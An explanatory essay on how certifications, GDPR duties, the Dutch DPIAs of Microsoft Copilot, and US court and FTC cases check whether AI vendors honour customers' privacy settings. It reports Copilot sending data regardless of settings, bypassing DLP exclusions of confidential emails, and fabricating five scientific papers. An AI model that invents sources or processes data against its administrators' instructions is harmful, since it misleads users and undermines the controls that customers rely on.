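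ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's policies, risk assessments and responsibilities for managing AI. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. An auditor might ask whether the vendor had considered the risk of an assistant reading confidential files, and what it did about it. The standard doesn't require the auditor to test the vendor's controls by labelling a payroll file confidential and asking the assistant about it.

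NIST's SP 800-53A comes closest to testing whether a system follows its administrator's settings. It is a set of assessment procedures rather than a certificate, and it gives assessors three methods for checking the controls in NIST's catalogue. They can examine documents, settings and logs, interview the people responsible, and test a mechanism by operating it and comparing the actual result with the expected one. All three methods can be used to check a rule about who may open a file. But assessors choose how to combine the methods and how deep to go, so a control can pass mostly on documents and interviews.

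| | Who sets the scope? | What period does it cover? | Do new AI features enter automatically? | Does anyone try the customer's settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The vendor's managers | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | No | Only if the vendor lists the setting as a control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation | Three years, with yearly audits | Only if they fall within the stated scope | Not required |
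| NIST SP 800-53A | The organisation responsible for the system | Whatever the assessment plan sets | No | Only if the plan includes such a test |

These audits still have some value for a customer, who couldn't check a vendor's code review or incident handling from outside. Careful review and quick responses to incidents probably make faults rarer and shorter. But the haulage company can't infer from any of the three that its payroll rule works in Excel.

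### What European law asks of vendor and customer

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. A company that buys Copilot is normally the controller, and Microsoft is the processor. The UK has kept nearly the same rules.

Under Article 28, the processor may handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions. It must also give the controller the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. Article 32 requires both to secure the data and, where appropriate, to regularly test whether their security measures work. Under Article 35, the controller alone must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks and the measures against them, before using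 personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk.

Microsoft's standard data protection terms count both the customer's product configuration, which includes administrator settings, and the product documentation as part of the customer's instructions. If Copilot summarises an email that a DLP policy should have excluded, the customer can argue that Microsoft didn't follow those instructions. The argument is much weaker if the documentation says the policy doesn't cover such emails, because the documentation is also part of the instructions.

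Few small companies will use their right to inspect. Large vendors' standard contracts usually offer existing audit reports first, so the haulage company would be relying on SOC 2 again. Vendors also provide templates for the paperwork. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) gives public bodies a Copilot template that broadly follows one from Ireland's data protection regulator. heise online's *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot* covers a newer documentation kit, which Microsoft prepared in consultation with the Bavarian and Hessian authorities. The templates save customers a lot of work, but filling one in from Microsoft's help pages doesn't show them how the software actually behaves.

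### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

Dutch public bodies share the cost of assessing vendors' products. SLM Rijk, an office in the Ministry of Justice, negotiates with large software vendors for the central government, and SURF does similar work for universities and research institutes. The consultancy Privacy Company assessed Microsoft's Copilot for both. In *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, SURF promises that its assessments are independent and always public, and stresses that they are only advice. It also works towards a text that the vendor can support, which could soften some of the wording. SURF's compliance team had ten employees when it started in January 2024, compared with Microsoft's 221,000.

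According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the assessors used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and intercepted the network traffic. They counted 208 types of telemetry event, small reports that software sends to its maker about how people use it. They also examined Microsoft's replies to access requests, in which people ask for the personal data a company holds on them, and tested the accuracy of Copilot's answers to questions.

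The first assessment, published in December 2024, found four high risks and six low ones. Three of the high risks arose because Microsoft was not open about the data it collected on people's use of Copilot, and the fourth was that Copilot might produce false information about people.

Some of the findings concern settings that did less than an administrator might expect. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarised them for its members:

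- The privacy setting for diagnostic data had no effect on Required Service Data, which Copilot sent to Microsoft whatever the user chose.
- Consumer versions of Copilot remained available in Microsoft 365 apps and Windows even where an organisation had blocked Copilot. Administrators could turn them off centrally, but had to know that they were still there.
- Copilot's connection to Bing was on by default. Microsoft acts as a controller for Bing, so it could use that data for its own commercial purposes.

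Microsoft's *Required service data* explains that this data is needed to deliver a function and keep it secure and up to date. That is a fair reason for collecting some of it, but at the time of the first assessment, Microsoft had not published exactly which personal data it collected, so customers couldn't judge how much was necessary. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had processed data outside its customers' instructions, although its agreement with the Dutch government made it a processor.

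In its summary, the IBD warns that Copilot can reach poorly protected SharePoint files even if the user lacks the necessary access, which would contradict Microsoft's assurance about permissions. SLM Rijk itself says that Copilot works with existing permissions. The IBD probably meant files that people could open but should not have been able to.

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) advised that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, though small, well-supervised pilots could continue. SLM Rijk also began a wider assessment of fundamental rights but stopped because the method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reports that SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

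The IBD relayed a blunter measure from the assessment, withholding Copilot licences from accounts with access to sensitive data such as personnel files. At the haulage company, the payroll clerk would then have no Copilot, so a fault in the payroll rule could not expose the spreadsheet through the clerk's account.

### What Microsoft changed

Until then, Microsoft could formally keep the usage data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. For a long-serving municipal employee, that could exceed ten years. In a letter to SLM Rijk, Microsoft committed to limiting this to 18 months by 4 April 2025, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. It also promised a guide to its replies to access requests and a fuller account of the data it collected. Some fields in those replies had been empty, and Microsoft later explained that it didn't collect data for them.

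In *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz, who led Microsoft's Dutch public sector business, said the company considered all four concerns addressed before the deadline. On accuracy, de Ranitz pointed to investments including Microsoft's recent ISO 42001 certification.

The assessors weren't satisfied on that point. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five cited the same one of the ten articles in SharePoint. A vendor can deserve its certificate for a well-run AI management process even if its product makes up papers.

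Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lowered two of the four high risks to low and the other two, accuracy and the 18-month retention period, to medium. In total, nine risks were now low, but only if institutions took the recommended measures, such as blocking Bing. The assessors could not yet verify some of Microsoft's changes and wanted more information about a new "Workplace Harms" filter, which Microsoft had described in four sentences and customers could not adjust or turn off. SURF, which had advised against using Copilot, now recommended caution instead.

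On 27 May 2026, Microsoft announced that the latest reassessment had left this advice unchanged. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that the same two medium risks remain. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and the post's statement that customers can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR is Microsoft's view rather than the assessors'.

The Dutch work is much closer to what a customer needs than a certificate is. The assessors tested the product, published what they found, and got Microsoft to make changes that apply to other customers too. However, by intercepting traffic they could see what leaves a laptop, but not whether Microsoft deletes that data after 18 months. The September update also covered only paid education licences.

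An assessment can also miss what happens between its dates. Between the September update and the May verdict, customers reported the fault with confidential emails and Microsoft repaired it, but Kimmijser's account of the verdict doesn't mention it. Default settings can also change between assessments. De Ranitz wrote that the EU Data Boundary guarantees that Microsoft processes and stores data in Europe. TechRadar's *new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* reports that Microsoft is enabling "flex routing" by default, which can send Copilot's processing outside the EU at busy times. A customer whose own DPIA relied on European processing would have to notice the change and turn flex routing off.

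### A jury considers Google's tracking switch

In the United States, a jury heard *Rodriguez v. Google*, a case about privacy settings in people's Google accounts. Many apps from other companies contain Google's analytics code. Anibal Rodriguez and others sued in 2020, alleging that Google used this code to collect data on how they used those apps even after they had turned off "Web & App Activity" and a supplementary setting beneath it.

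Google argued that the data was not tied to anyone's identity and that users had consented. It said users would have known that the switch didn't cover data kept elsewhere, because it had told them they could control what it saved "in your Google Account". After the verdict, Google still maintained that when people turn off personalisation, "we honor that choice" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*).

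Jurors told MLex that they were split almost evenly at first and worked through Google's long privacy policy together. They accepted that people had let Google use their data by agreeing to the policy, but they didn't think this counted as consent once someone had turned the two settings off.

On 3 September 2025, the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and the closely related claim of intrusion upon seclusion, but not for breaking California's computer fraud law. It awarded $425,651,947 and no punitive damages. The class had 98 million users, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026), so the award comes to about $4.34 each before legal costs.

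The plaintiffs then asked Judge Richard Seeborg to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits, stop the collection, and destroy the data and any models built with it. They also asked him to appoint an independent monitor. He refused all of these requests in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). In his view, Google had broken the law by misdescribing the collection, not by the collection itself, and had since corrected the description. The settings page now warns that, regardless of the settings, "Google can collect and use data that is not associated with your account".

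The vendor may therefore still collect the same data from someone who turns the setting off today, but the notice above the switch is now accurate. The judge's reasoning makes sense for a claim about a broken promise, but it also means a vendor with a scope gap may be able to limit its future liability by rewriting a help page, which is usually cheaper than changing the product. The GDPR is stricter, because a company that describes its processing accurately still needs a lawful basis for it and may not collect more data than it needs.

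MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that Seeborg had again declined to set the verdict aside. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September but had not yet made its arguments to the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

Plaintiffs have found it harder to sue over an AI assistant. Another group accused Google of secretly tracking private emails, chats and video calls through Gemini. A California judge dismissed the case because they had not been specific enough about what data Google had accessed, but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. Ordinary users would struggle to supply those details, since the records of what an assistant read are on the vendor's servers.

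### Regulators and broken promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and has applied it to AI companies' promises about data. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies selling access to AI models that they could break the law if they trained on customers' data after promising not to, wherever they made that promise. The next month, they added that quietly changing terms to permit new uses of data could also be unfair or deceptive. Both warnings were blog posts, which show how FTC staff interpret the law but don't create rules.

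A 2021 FTC case concerned a setting much like those in AI products. The photo app Ever told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The app's maker, Everalbum, had also used some of their photos to develop its face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos, the kind of remedy Seeborg refused in *Rodriguez*. Deletion is a much stronger deterrent than a new help page, because the company loses what it gained from using the photos.

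State regulators have had some success with Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that opts users out of the sale and sharing of their personal data. Kochar and colleagues write that two earlier signals failed because nobody enforced them. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over this one, and compliance is improving slowly. From 2027, California will require every browser to include the signal. Investigators can check compliance by visiting a website with the signal on and watching which trackers still load. They can't check a training opt-out from outside in this way, so a regulator who suspected a violation would probably have to demand the vendor's records.

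### New standards and the White House deadline

In August 2025, NIST proposed writing versions of its control catalogue for AI systems, including assistants and agents. FedRAMP has been testing a route to approval, called 20x, that relies more on automated checks and less on long written descriptions. Automated checks can run every day, so they would catch a changed value much sooner than a yearly audit. But if they read only saved values, they would still miss a change in what a setting means.

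Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Microsoft, whose controls account for many of the failures described so far, isn't among them. The reported terms don't mention customers' settings, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still cover them.

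### What an auditor could add

SOC 2 already allows a better test, because the vendor writes the list of controls. Microsoft could include a control such as "Copilot does not use the contents of items that a customer's DLP policy excludes" and name every surface where it holds. The auditor would then have to test it and report any exceptions. A large customer could ask for such a control in its next contract.

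The auditor would need ordinary customer accounts and a procedure like the canary tests that a customer can run, repeated throughout the period. GitHub's policy table has 72 combinations, and sending 59 requests for each, enough to rule out a 5% leak rate, would take 4,248 requests. A script could send most of them, but someone would have to set up each surface and read a sample of the answers. Many combinations depend on fixed code and would need far fewer requests.

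An auditor inside the vendor could also ask engineers for every route an assistant can use to open a file, and confirm that each one leads to an enforcement point. Customers cannot do this, and it should reveal routes that outsiders would not think to test, such as one through a rarely used folder.

Customers would still need to hear about changes between reports. Vendors often cover this period with a "bridge letter", in which their own managers state whether anything important has changed. An auditor could instead compare each release with the last list of tested surfaces and notify customers when a control covers less than before or doesn't cover a new feature.

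A vendor might resist because frequent tests cost money and a published list of gaps could help an attacker or an employee who wants to get around a rule. The auditor could give the vendor a short time to fix a fault before publishing it. The tests could also miss a fault that affects only some tenants, and a vendor that recognised the auditor's accounts could give them special treatment. Using several accounts with different licences and settings would reduce both problems.

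The vendor normally pays for its own SOC 2 report and decides who may read it. Under the Dutch arrangement, the customers commission the assessment and publish it. The haulage company could not afford a 217-page study of Copilot, but it can read SURF's for free and start with the settings the assessors recommend.
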